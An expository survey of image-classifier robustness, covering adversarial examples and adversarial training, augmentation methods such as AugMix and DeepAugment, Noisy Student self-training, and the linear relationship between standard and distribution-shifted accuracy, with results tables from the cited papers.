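Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

f(x) is the label the network assigns to x, and ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used gradients to reduce a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l. The method produced a misclassified copy of every image they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. AlexNet labeled every altered photograph in their illustrations "ostrich".

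Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on a separate half of the data. The mistakes are therefore not specific to one training run, and an attacker can prepare images on one network and use them against another.

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

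ImageNet-C therefore measures average performance, with mCE averaging errors over corruptions that are the same for every network, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every change in an allowed set, such as all changes of at most 4 steps per colour value. Researchers can't try every allowed change, so they report accuracy against the strongest attack they can run, and a stronger attack may lower the figure.

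*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is the linear nature of neural networks. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.04.

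Their fast gradient sign method applies this idea to a real network. It moves every colour value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

### Accuracy and adversarial robustness in 18 networks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet and VGG to NASNet. They drew 1,000 validation images, left out those that a network already misclassified, and chose a random wrong label as the target for each image. Attacks that take many small gradient steps reached the target for nearly every image on every network. Because the success rates were too similar to distinguish the networks, Su and colleagues compared the smallest change to an image that worked.

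They measured this change in several ways. For the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, they fitted the formula

change = 0.029 × ln(top-1 error) + 0.062

AlexNet's error of 43.1% gives 0.038, or about 10 steps out of 255, and NASNet's error of 17.3% gives 0.011, or about 3 steps. Su and colleagues concluded that researchers had sacrificed robustness in pursuing accuracy. They found the same trend when they used only the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

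The formula describes the best combinations of accuracy and robustness available in 2018, but it doesn't show that higher accuracy makes a network fragile. It was fitted to only six networks, all on the frontier of the comparison, meaning that no other network beat any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Along such a frontier, robustness has to fall as accuracy rises, whatever the cause.

Several networks did not fit the trend. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the easiest to fool, although AlexNet, with 56.9%, was the hardest. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families (GoogLeNet was the first Inception network), deeper networks were more accurate and slightly more robust to this kind of change. Differences between families were larger than differences within them, so Su and colleagues considered architecture more important than size.

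Images altered to fool VGG-16 or VGG-19 also fooled other networks unusually often, whereas most images altered to fool other models fooled only networks from the same family. Su and colleagues suggest this is because later networks built on VGG's plain convolutional design.

AlexNet makes more errors on ImageNet-C than the VGG networks, ResNets and DenseNets, yet it took the largest adversarial changes to fool it. The later networks had improved on average-case corruption but not in the worst case. AlexNet was hardly secure, since changing pixel values by 10 steps out of 255 is a small change.

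### Training on the worst case

The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two levels:

min_θ E [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches the allowed set S for the change δ that gives the highest loss on image x with label y. The outer part is training, which adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize the average of this highest loss over the images. If the highest loss on an image is low enough, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it.

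For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). If each colour value may change by at most 4, for example, PGD might start from a random point within that limit and move each value by 1 in the direction that increases the loss. It then recomputes the gradient and moves again, usually several times. Whenever a value goes past the limit, PGD sets it back to the limit. The network then trains on the altered image with its correct label.

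PGD finds a damaging change to an image, but not necessarily the most damaging one. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for MNIST was more than 89% accurate and their best for CIFAR-10 was 46% accurate. They also reported that networks need much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images, because the boundary between the classes has to be more complicated.

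Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already applied adversarial training to ImageNet, but reported robustness only to single-step attacks. At first, some of their networks did better on adversarial images than on clean ones, because the attack used the correct label to compute its changes and the networks learned to recognise the pattern this left.

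A weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 on clean images and on versions altered by a 10-step attack, with an extra loss that encouraged similar scores for both versions of an image. The model classified 47.3% of images correctly under a 10-step attack but only 3.3% under a 2,000-step attack.

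Xie and Yuille also found that batch normalisation interfered with training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The two kinds produce different means and standard deviations inside the network, so shared statistics suit neither. The table gives their results for ResNet-152 when each colour value could change by up to 16 steps:

| Training images | Normalisation in the test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 2,000-step attack |
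|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | ordinary | 78.9% | not given |
| Adversarial only | ordinary | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | shared | not given | 20.9% |
| Both | separate, adversarial statistics | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both | separate, clean statistics | 79.3% | not given |

These attacks each targeted one randomly chosen wrong label. Causing any wrong label is easier, so accuracy could be lower against an attacker with that goal.

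Adding layers helped adversarial training more than ordinary training. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points, but raised the accuracy of normally trained networks on clean images by only 0.5. Accuracy under attack was still rising at 638 layers. Xie and Yuille attribute this to adversarial images being harder to fit, so that even ResNet-152 is too small for them.

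But using fixed normalisation statistics for the last ten epochs added 3.0 points to ResNet-152, more than the extra 186 layers did. The 638-layer network was also less accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-152, at 68.7% against 78.9%.

### AdvProp

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which treats adversarial examples as additional training data to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It uses separate normalisation statistics for the adversarial examples.

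For each batch of clean images, AdvProp uses PGD to make an adversarial copy, running the network with a second set of batch-normalisation layers. It then computes the loss on the clean images with the main set and on the copy with the second set. Both passes share all other layers, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. AdvProp discards the second set after training, so the finished network is no larger or slower than one trained without it.

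The table compares EfficientNets with and without AdvProp. A lower mCE is better.

| Network | mCE, ordinary | mCE, AdvProp | ImageNet-A, ordinary | ImageNet-A, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| B1 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| B2 | 64.1 | 61.4 | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| B3 | 62.9 | 57.8 | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| B4 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 26.4% | 27.9% |
| B5 | 62.3 | 56.2 | 29.4% | 34.4% |
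| B6 | 60.6 | 53.6 | 34.5% | 40.6% |
| B7 | 59.4 | 52.9 | 37.7% | 44.7% |

In the ordinary networks, compound scaling by itself lowered mCE by 10 points from B0 to B4, but by only 1.3 from B4 to B7. Image size may be part of the reason. Cihang Xie and colleagues kept the corrupted images at 224 pixels, while B7 normally takes 600-pixel images, so the mismatch between training and testing was greater for the larger networks.

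Larger networks gained more from AdvProp. It lowered mCE by an average of 3.9 points for B0 to B4 and 6.5 points for B5 to B7. On clean images, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 points for those larger than B4. Small networks did best with weak attacks. B0 reached 77.6% accuracy when the attack could change each colour value by at most 1 step, but 77.1% when the limit was 4 steps. B7 did slightly better with the stronger attack.

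Separate normalisation accounts for about half of B7's improvement on ImageNet-C. Training B7 on both clean and adversarial images with shared normalisation lowered its mCE from 59.4 to 56.0, and normalising the two kinds of image separately lowered it further to 52.9. On clean images, the two versions differed in accuracy by only 0.1 points.

With a five-step attack, AdvProp takes seven forward and backward passes through the network per batch instead of one. Five make the adversarial images, and two train the network on the clean and adversarial batches. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting training to 15 epochs to save computation made the results much worse, and proposes ways to make the adversarial images with less computation.

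### AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix

Augmentation can also improve robustness without adversarial examples. AutoAugment, part of EfficientNet's training recipe, searches for effective combinations of distortions such as rotation and shearing. RandAugment avoids most of the search by applying distortions chosen at random from the same list, with a single strength setting for all of them.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed AugMix to help classifiers handle unfamiliar corruptions. It makes three altered versions of a photograph, each by applying one to three random operations in a row. It blends the three with random weights, then blends the result with the original. A long chain of distortions can make an image unrecognisable, but blending keeps the result close to the original while adding variety.

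AugMix also adds a term to the loss. For each photograph, the network computes its confidences p₁ for the original and p₂ and p₃ for two AugMix versions. If M is their average, the extra term is proportional to

JS = ⅓ × [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)]

KL measures how far one set of confidences is from another. The term is zero when the network gives the same confidences for all three images, and grows as the confidences diverge.

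Hendrycks and colleagues tested the methods with ResNet-50. The table gives the clean error, the mCE and the corruption error for four of the 15 corruptions. The mCE and corruption errors are scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. "Random operations" resembles RandAugment but also chooses the strength of each operation at random.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Contrast | Pixelation |
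|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 | 79 | 84 | 79 | 77 |
| Random operations | 23.6% | 76.1 | 70 | 82 | 75 | 73 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 72.7 | 69 | 80 | 70 | 57 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 | 65 | 66 | 58 | 69 |

AugMix lowered the mCE by 12.2 points without enlarging the network, slightly more than the 11.3-point difference between EfficientNet-B0 and B7. Accuracy rose by roughly ten points on corrupted images, compared with 1.5 on clean ones. Some of this improvement may come from longer training, since Hendrycks and colleagues mention 180 epochs only for AutoAugment and AugMix. The standard network's mCE is also about 4 points higher than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error, so small differences between separately trained networks mean little.

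In tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, applying random operations to the training images lowered a Wide ResNet's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the loss term reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more varied training images.

AugMix improved results on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, including noise, although its augmentations included no noise or blur. Augmentations may help only because they resemble the test corruptions, so Hendrycks and colleagues also removed overlapping operations from both AugMix and AutoAugment for their comparison. These included changes to brightness and contrast, which are in AutoAugment's full list and are also ImageNet-C corruptions.

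AugMix's training images resemble some of the test corruptions even with identical operations removed. Blending several shifted or rotated copies of a photograph softens edges and lowers contrast, and two of AugMix's largest gains were on motion blur and contrast. The overlap is more direct on ImageNet-P, which shifts and rotates images as AugMix does in training. AugMix reduced the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4.

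### Noisy Student

Noisy Student adds unlabelled photographs to the training set. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*. (Qizhe Xie led this work, and Cihang Xie led the work on AdvProp.) The method has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on ImageNet.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled photographs and save its confidences as "pseudo-labels".
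3. Train a student of the same size or larger on both sets, with noise. RandAugment distorts the images, while dropout and stochastic depth switch off parts of the network at random.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The teacher labels undistorted photographs using its whole network, but the student must reproduce those labels despite the noise. The student therefore learns to give the same answer for different versions of a photograph. Without noise, it could copy the teacher and learn nothing new.

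The unlabelled photographs came from JFT, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. Qizhe Xie and colleagues ignored JFT's labels and used EfficientNet-B0 to select up to 130,000 photographs per ImageNet category. They kept only photographs that B0 classified with more than 30% confidence, and duplicated some in categories that had too few. The resulting set contained 81 million different photographs.

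The first teacher was EfficientNet-B7. The students were EfficientNet-L2, a wider and deeper version with 480 million parameters. Three rounds of training gave accuracies of 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%. The table compares L2 with and without Noisy Student, using the 299-pixel versions of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P:

| Test | L2 | L2 with Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
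| ImageNet-A accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C accuracy | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-C mCE | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P mean flip rate | 23.7 | 12.2 |

Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on ordinary images, 11.2 on corrupted ones and 34 on ImageNet-A, though ImageNet-A exaggerates differences between strong networks. Size cannot explain these gains because the networks compared were the same size.

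Qizhe Xie and colleagues acknowledge that RandAugment's changes to brightness and contrast overlap with ImageNet-C. These changes directly affect two of the 15 corruptions, and a perfect score on two typical corruptions would lower an mCE of 42.5 by about 6 points, but it actually fell by 14. Image size also affected the scores. With 224-pixel test images, L2's mCE was 47.5 without Noisy Student and 30.0 with it.

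Qizhe Xie and colleagues tested the ingredients separately, but only on ordinary ImageNet images:

- **Size:** Enlarging B7 to L2 without extra data added 0.5 points, and Noisy Student then added 2.9. A B1 student with a B0 teacher reached 79.5%, only 0.3 points above a B1 trained on ImageNet alone.
- **Noise:** With 130 million unlabelled images, counting duplicates, a B5 student improved from 84.0% to 85.1%. Without noise on those images it reached 84.3%. With only 1.3 million unlabelled images and no noise, it did no better than its teacher.
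- **Extra data:** B4 reached 84.0% with all the unlabelled images and 83.9% with a sixteenth of them. With 1/128 it reached 83.4%, just above the 83.2% it had without the method.

On ordinary images, noise accounted for most of B5's gain, and a small fraction of the extra photographs was enough for B4. These experiments don't show which part of the method produced the much larger gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

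Noisy Student gave little protection against deliberate attacks. It raised L2's accuracy only from 1.1% to 4.4% under a ten-step PGD attack that could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average error of four networks on corrupted images only from 29.0% to 27.2%, and raised their average error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%.

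## Separating robustness from accuracy, 2020 to today

AugMix and Noisy Student raised accuracy on both shifted and ordinary images. In 2020, Taori and colleagues used a large collection of existing networks to estimate how far such gains on shifted images exceed what higher accuracy on ordinary images predicts.

### Effective and relative robustness

If acc₁(f) is network f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on shifted images, its effective robustness is

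ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here β(x) is the expected accuracy on the shifted test for a network with accuracy x on the standard test. A network that matches this expectation has a ρ of zero.

Taori and colleagues obtain β by fitting a straight line to the accuracies of standard networks, which are trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and without any technique intended to make them robust. They first convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit is 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 75% and 2.20 at 90%, and rises without limit as p approaches 100%. An improvement from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is therefore larger on this scale than one from 50% to 55%. Of the scales they tried, straight lines fit best on this one.

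Two networks from the ImageNet-V2 tests are enough to show the steps. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the original images and 44.0% on the new ones, which are logits of 0.26 and −0.24. PNASNet scored 82.9% and 72.2%, or 1.58 and 0.95. The line through these two points is

logit(acc₂) = 0.91 × logit(acc₁) − 0.48

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original images, a logit of 1.28. The line predicts a logit of 0.69 on the new images, or 66.5%, and the network scored 67.0%. Its effective robustness is therefore 0.5 points on this rough line, and 0.27 points on the line that Taori and colleagues fitted to all their standard networks.

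A network can have a high ρ without being useful. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that mixing a network's answers with random guesses can put the result above the trend. Suppose a program uses PNASNet's answer for 68% of the images and guesses for the rest. It would score about 56% on the original images, much like AlexNet, but 49% on the new ones, where AlexNet scores 44%. Its ρ would be about 5 points, but PNASNet alone scores 72% on the new images.

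Taori and colleagues therefore use a second measure, relative robustness. For a network f′ made by changing the training or design of f, it is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The program that mixes PNASNet with guessing has a τ of −23 points. A useful method needs a positive ρ and a positive τ.

### 204 networks under 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions. Seventy-eight were standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and others used robustness techniques or much more training data. The natural shifts included ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB.

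On ImageNet-V2, the line fitted the standard networks almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00. (r² is the share of the variation between networks that the line accounts for.) The value was 0.95 on ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid frames. It was 0.83 on the YouTube-BB frames, possibly because their categories match ImageNet's less closely.

The table gives some of the results. The last column is the average accuracy over 38 variants of image corruption, including those in ImageNet-C.

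| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNet-V2 (points) | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% | −0.28 | 21.55% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.22% | 0.18 | 37.94% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | −0.77 | 41.59% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 0.27 | 47.81% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.53% | −0.79 | 43.84% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.11% | 0.17 | 60.28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AutoAugment | 84.33% | 0.32 | 62.77% |

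From AlexNet to EfficientNet-B7, accuracy rose by 28 points on ImageNet and 41 points on corrupted images. On ImageNet-V2, the line implies a rise from 44% to about 74%. Only 0.6 of those 30 points go beyond what the higher ImageNet accuracy predicts.

Even 0.6 points may be chance. The study includes several ResNet-50s with ordinary training, and their ρ on ImageNet-V2 ranges from −0.77 to 0.31.

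Because the line is fitted to the standard networks, their average ρ is close to zero whatever the line's slope. A ρ near zero therefore does not show that large and small networks lose the same amount of accuracy under a shift. If every larger network lost less than every smaller one, the line would be steeper, but ρ would stay the same.

On corrupted images the slope is above 1, so the more accurate networks lose less. Between clean and corrupted images, the logit of accuracy falls by 1.55 for AlexNet, 1.50 for ResNet-50, 1.43 for EfficientNet-B0 and 1.18 for EfficientNet-B5. On ImageNet-V2 the slope is slightly below 1, so the more accurate networks lose slightly more on this scale. Enlarging EfficientNet therefore seems to have made it somewhat more resistant to corruption but no more resistant to a change of photographs, and ρ alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

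### What more training data added

Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, most of those clearly above the ImageNet-V2 line had trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student, which used Google's JFT images, had a ρ of 1.11 points, meaning its accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6. Several ResNeXts trained on a billion Instagram images had a ρ of around 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million JFT images had a ρ of −0.23, so a large number of training images is not enough by itself to put a network above the line.

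The Instagram networks allow a cleaner comparison, because one of them has the same architecture as a network trained only on ImageNet. The Instagram network was trained with hashtags as labels, then trained further on ImageNet. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested this pair and three wider Instagram networks on corrupted images. All five are ResNeXt-101s with 32 groups of channels in their first blocks, and the table lists them by channels per group. The accuracies and ρ come from Taori and colleagues, and the mCE comes from Orhan.

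| Channels per group | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNet-V2 (points) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ImageNet | 79.3% | −0.34 | 66.6 |
| 8 | Instagram and ImageNet | 82.7% | 1.59 | 51.7 |
| 16 | Instagram and ImageNet | 84.2% | 1.51 | 48.8 |
| 32 | Instagram and ImageNet | 85.1% | 1.54 | 47.0 |
| 48 | Instagram and ImageNet | 85.4% | 1.26 | 45.7 |

With the architecture fixed, training on the Instagram pictures lowered mCE by 14.9 and raised ρ by 1.9 points, which moved the network above the line on new photographs. Enlarging the network from 88 million to 829 million parameters then lowered mCE by another 6 but did not raise ρ, so accuracy on new photographs improved by no more than the line predicts.

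Training on Instagram pictures gave no real protection against deliberate attacks. Orhan found that the smallest Instagram network classified 34.4% of images correctly under a 10-step attack, compared with 0% for its ImageNet counterpart. Under a 50-step attack, the Instagram network's accuracy fell to 0.1%.

A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 had the highest ρ among these networks, 2.1 points. But it scored 76.2% on the standard test, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary ResNet-152. Based on its ρ and the rough line above, its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 would be about 66%, slightly below the ordinary network's 67%, so it has effective robustness but no relative robustness.

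Taori and colleagues also tested whether ρ would fall with less training data. They trained ResNet-50s on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell, but ρ on ImageNet-V2 did not change. This suggests that adding more pictures of the same kind doesn't raise ρ, and that the Instagram collection contributed something ImageNet lacked. But all the training sets were smaller than ImageNet, so more data might still raise ρ beyond that size.

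### Size, data and training length varied separately

Networks trained on more data are often also larger and trained for longer. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Djolonga, Yung and colleagues varied these factors one at a time. They compared ResNet-50 with a ResNet-101 three times as wide as usual. They first trained each network on between 1 million and 13 million images from ImageNet21k, for between 112,000 and 1.12 million steps, and then trained it further on ImageNet.

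Going from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest dataset and longest training reduced the wide network's errors on most shifted test sets by 20 to 30%. Replacing ResNet-50 with the wide network reduced errors on those test sets by 5 to 20%, and generally by more with more data and longer training. But with fewer than 13 million images, the wide network was less accurate after 1.12 million steps than after 457,000, probably because it overfitted.

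Those figures count all errors removed, including those that higher ImageNet accuracy would predict. A 20% reduction in errors lowers a 50% error rate by 10 points but a 15% error rate by only 3, so the same proportional reduction adds more points of accuracy on harder test sets. Taori and colleagues tested the same wide design after training on ImageNet21k. It reached 84.8% on ImageNet, but its effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNet-V2 was −1.35 points. Greater size and more data had made the model more accurate on shifted images but had not given it effective robustness on new photographs.

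Djolonga and colleagues evaluated 39 networks on 23 measures of robustness. They trained a simple program to tell 12 groups of networks apart, such as EfficientNets and Noisy Student networks, from their scores. Most of the robustness measures improved its guesses very little when added to ImageNet accuracy. Measures from test sets with different images or video frames helped most, while those from altered ImageNet images helped less.

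### Corruptions, new photographs and video

If corrupted images are a good substitute for newly collected photographs, a network with effective robustness to corruption should also have it on ImageNet-V2. Across networks with extra data or robustness techniques, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between the two, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNet-V2 was −0.05.

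One ResNet-50, for example, was trained on images altered with Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 51.8%, about ten points above that of an ordinary ResNet-50 with a similar training procedure. But its effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.05, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.7%.

The link was stronger for individual video frames, perhaps partly because they are often blurred or compressed. The correlation was 0.61 on ImageNet-Vid and 0.52 on YouTube-BB. But a correlation doesn't show that training on a corruption will help with video. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point on such images, while an ordinary one lost 12. When they had to classify neighbouring video frames consistently, they lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

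This video test counts an answer as correct only if the network is right on a chosen frame and on every similar frame among up to 20 neighbours. Adversarial training helps in one sense, since it teaches a network to ignore small changes. Adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 on YouTube-BB. Among ResNet-50s, however, their average τ was −8.5 and −0.7 respectively. They lost less accuracy between frames, but their initial accuracy was so low that the ordinary networks usually remained more accurate.

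EfficientNet-L2 trained with Noisy Student avoided this trade-off. It had high standard accuracy, and its ρ was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid and 7.4 on YouTube-BB.

### Paintings, shop fronts and clothes

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) challenged the conclusion that techniques developed on synthetic shifts do not help with natural ones. It introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet's builders had told annotators to accept only photographs, so these images differ clearly from the training set.

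They also introduced DeepAugment, an augmentation method that passes a training photograph through a network that outputs another image, such as one built for compression or sharpening. As the network processes the photograph, DeepAugment randomly changes the network's weights and internal values, for instance by setting some to zero or reversing their signs. This produces a distorted but recognisable photograph, and the classifier trains on both the distorted and original versions.

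The table gives top-1 error rates on ordinary photographs and on renditions from the same 200 categories:

| Network and training | Photographs | Renditions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet21k | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
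| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the error on renditions by 10.7 points but slightly increased the error on photographs, so higher standard accuracy cannot explain the gain. Adversarial training gave the smallest difference between the two error rates but the highest error on both sets.

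Larger models also made fewer errors on renditions. ResNet-152 had an error rate 5.2 percentage points lower than ResNet-50, and a larger ResNeXt improved on a smaller one by 4.8 points. These figures do not account for the improvement that higher standard accuracy would predict, so the gain from size is weaker evidence of robustness than the gain from augmentation.

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own tests. The ResNet-50 with both augmentations had a ρ of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, which confirms the improvement. On ImageNet-V2 its ρ was −0.08, and DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ObjectNet either. The two groups' measurements therefore agree more than their conclusions do. Synthetic augmentation helps with some natural shifts, including a change from photographs to drawings, but not with others.

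More data gave the largest gains on renditions, with a ρ of up to 29.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on Instagram images lowered a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram also includes pictures of drawings and toys. Without knowing how many of these were in the training set, nobody can tell whether the network generalized to an unfamiliar kind of picture or had trained on thousands of similar ones.

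Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken. All the methods that helped with ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions, including larger networks, helped with these too. This supports using artificial blur as a substitute for real blur, but not as a measure of robustness in general.

Two other tests showed the limits of the same methods. The first asked networks to identify types of business from Google Street View pictures of shop fronts, after training on pictures from the United States, Mexico and Canada. ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on pictures like those it was trained on, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France. The best augmentation, AugMix, reduced the French error only to 55.4%. The second test had networks identify items of clothing when their size, visibility or viewing angle changed. ResNet-152 scored about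 two points higher than ResNet-50 on both the standard and the shifted pictures, so the gap between the two sets stayed about the same.

### How widely the straight line holds

Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 trained models to test whether the close link between standard and shifted accuracy extends beyond ImageNet. The models included convolutional networks and much older methods, such as one that gives a picture the label of the most similar training picture. The researchers plotted the accuracies on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale and gives equally straight lines.

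| Training images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
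| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, regularisation or training length only moved it along the line, as did training on between 1% and 80% of the images. The old methods were less accurate than the neural networks but lay on the same line. The cause of this regularity is therefore not specific to convolution or to large networks.

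Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the relationship. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line on the wildlife camera images, but the usual line on satellite images and CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues suggest that this pretraining might help with new camera positions because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

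When ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 had to choose among its ten categories, they lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its newly collected version than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Some of the usual drop therefore comes from fitting the original dataset too closely. The ImageNet networks still lost some accuracy, which suggests that the new pictures are also somewhat harder for current methods.

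### A model that produces a straight line

Theories of distribution shift usually give only an upper limit on the difference between standard and shifted accuracy, and when the shift is large, that limit allows almost any result. Miller and colleagues therefore constructed a simple case in which a linear relationship between the two accuracies can be derived.

Suppose each image is a list of d numbers, and there are two equally common classes. Images of one class scatter around a point μ and those of the other around −μ, with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A linear classifier uses a list of weights θ to compute a weighted sum, and its answer depends on the sign of that sum. Its accuracy is

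acc₁ = Φ(m), where m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

As before, Φ is the share of the standard normal curve to the left of a point, so m is the accuracy on the probit scale. A shift now changes μ to aμ + bΔ and σ to cσ, where Δ is a random direction and a, b and c are positive constants. Substituting these into the formula gives

acc₂ = Φ( (a/c) × m + (b/cσ) × θ·Δ / ‖θ‖ )

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so this term is typically about b/(cσ√d). With 150,528 numbers per image, √d is 388 and the term is close to zero.

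If a/c is 0.7, for example, a classifier with 84.1% standard accuracy has m = 1 and gets Φ(0.7), or 75.8%, on shifted images. One with 97.7% standard accuracy has m = 2 and gets Φ(1.4), or 91.9%. Classifiers with quite different weights fall on the same line.

The derivation assumes that the classifier's weights are unrelated to the direction of the shift. An attacker violates this assumption by choosing the direction after inspecting the network, which fits the finding that networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly under attack. Extra training data that contains information about the shift can also violate the assumption, but in a way that makes the network more robust. The theoretical model is far simpler than real photographs and neural networks, so it shows how a straight line can arise but does not prove that the same mechanism produces it in practice.

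### Where the line breaks down

The theory also predicts that the straight line will break down under ordinary Gaussian noise. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so pixel values vary much more in some directions than in others. Gaussian noise changes this pattern by adding the same variation in every direction. The line should survive if the noise varies in the same pattern as the images.

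Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise that copied the pattern of variation in CIFAR-10 images. They also found that the linear fit was better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every type of corruption, but did not determine why.

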